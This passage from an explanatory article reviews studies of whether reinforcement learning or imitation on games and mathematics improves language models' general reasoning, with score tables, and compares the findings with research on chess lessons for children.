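- Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, and its performance collapsed. This is a weaker control, because the model's own moves still affected who won. They also tested models from outside the Qwen family.

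These controls are good evidence that the models needed informative feedback. They don't show that the models gained a new ability, because correct feedback can also bring out an existing one.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) comes closer to testing this. After its initial training, a 7-billion-weight model trained only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This result, too, could come from making a rare success more common, because a model can fail 32 times at a problem it sometimes solves. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has only about a 15% chance of solving it within 32. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about 81%.

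### Games compared with other practice

Another control is to give the model the same amount of practice at something else. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and added SPIRAL's three. A larger model played all 29 games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller models learned only from the larger model's play at SPIRAL's games, or from its solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on 13 tests.

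| Model | Before | SPIRAL's games | All 29 games | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 53.7% |

For the first three models, the subject of the larger model's reasoning made little difference. Self-play afterwards added only 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. The reasoning was still essential, since Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8% when Li and colleagues kept only the moves.

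Training on more kinds of games also helped. With the number of practice games held fixed, going from four families of games to 23 raised the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1% to 63.5%.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a stronger model to imitate. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 small video games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. On 3,100 reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%, the games copy 63.5%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the programming copy 59.0%. The researchers trained each copy only once, so another run might reverse the small lead of games over mathematics.

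Part of the gain may come from shorter answers. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5% after game training. If just under half of the answers that now finished in time were correct, that would account for the whole gain. The model had only 4,096 tokens for each turn in the games, which may have taught it to be brief. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced unfinished answers. The game-trained model did no better on competition mathematics than before (78.4% compared with 78.6%), and its ability to fix real software showed no clear change.

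### Practising only mathematics

Mathematics can also serve as the narrow task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that many were better at mathematics but not at other things. Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and trained another on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

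| Tests | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.)

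Much of the gain on other reasoning tests comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7%. Excluding that test, reinforcement learning still added 9.5 points, while imitation added less than one.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning changing a model less than imitation does. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, while imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing, which can damage unrelated abilities. Their measurements of the models' word probabilities and internal activity support this. The size of the training steps may also matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later comparison on the same collection of problems, uses a learning rate 50 times as high for imitation as for reinforcement learning.

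Imitation produced most of the gains in GameSmith, so it isn't always harmful. But Huan and colleagues found that two models can reach similar scores on a narrow task while one improves elsewhere and the other gets worse. They didn't include a run with random rewards, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ability the model already had.

### Chess lessons for children

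Many schools teach chess in the hope that it will improve children's thinking in general. Strong players tend to be more intelligent than other people, but *Your move* notes that intelligent people may be more likely to take up chess. To find out whether chess helps, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others.

The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess instruction, with 2,788 children who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. Their paper, *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, reports an effect of 0.38 standard deviations for mathematics, 0.25 for literacy and 0.34 for overall cognitive ability. The mathematics effect would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 65% of the comparison group.

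Almost none of these studies had an active control group, in which children do some other new and interesting activity. Without one, the benefit could come from the novelty, the extra attention or the children's expectations. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet found smaller effects in better-designed studies, for music lessons and memory training as well as chess.

*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports two experiments with active controls. One compared chess with checkers among 233 children, and the other compared chess with Go among 52. The chess group did not do significantly better at mathematics in either experiment. A much larger trial in England, with nearly 4,000 pupils, found no benefit a year after the lessons ended, even though its control group had no special activity.

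The advantage of games also shrinks when researchers compare them with other kinds of training. GameSmith's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 17.0 points, but only 1.7 points more than other reasoning problems did. In GlyphBench, the gain of 7.4 points falls to 1.2 when compared with mathematics training. Unlike a placebo, the other training also improved the models. The small differences therefore show that games have little special value, but the models still got better at tasks they hadn't practised.

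### What the model could already do

A child who learns chess can usually already work through a problem step by step, so what they learn is mostly about chess. A base language model has been trained on a lot of mathematics but may use it badly. Practising poker can teach it to consider each case and finish its answer, which also helps with other problems where it already has the relevant knowledge. Deep Blue had no knowledge or abilities outside chess that getting better at chess could improve.

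If this is right, the same practice should help some models much more than others, and it did. In Li and colleagues' experiment, imitating play at SPIRAL's three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 15.1 points and lowered Mistral-Nemo's by 0.4. In the original experiment, self-play added 8.0 points for Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics, but only 2.0 for the ordinary Llama model. However, those two models differed in more than mathematics training, because only the ordinary one had been trained to follow instructions.

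How much a model already knows can even limit how well it learns the game. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a language model trained on chess by reinforcement learning. It made fewer illegal moves and stopped announcing false checkmates, but the quality of its moves levelled off. Earlier researchers had seen the same plateau and attributed it to gaps in what their model understood about chess before training. AlphaZero needed no such understanding to start with, but it had a tree search and millions of practice games.

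Training on a narrow task can contribute to a system's general ability if the system is already broad. The evidence comes from small models, with 4 to 12 billion weights in the main game experiments. The best current models already reason at length and check their work, so they may gain little from training on simple games.
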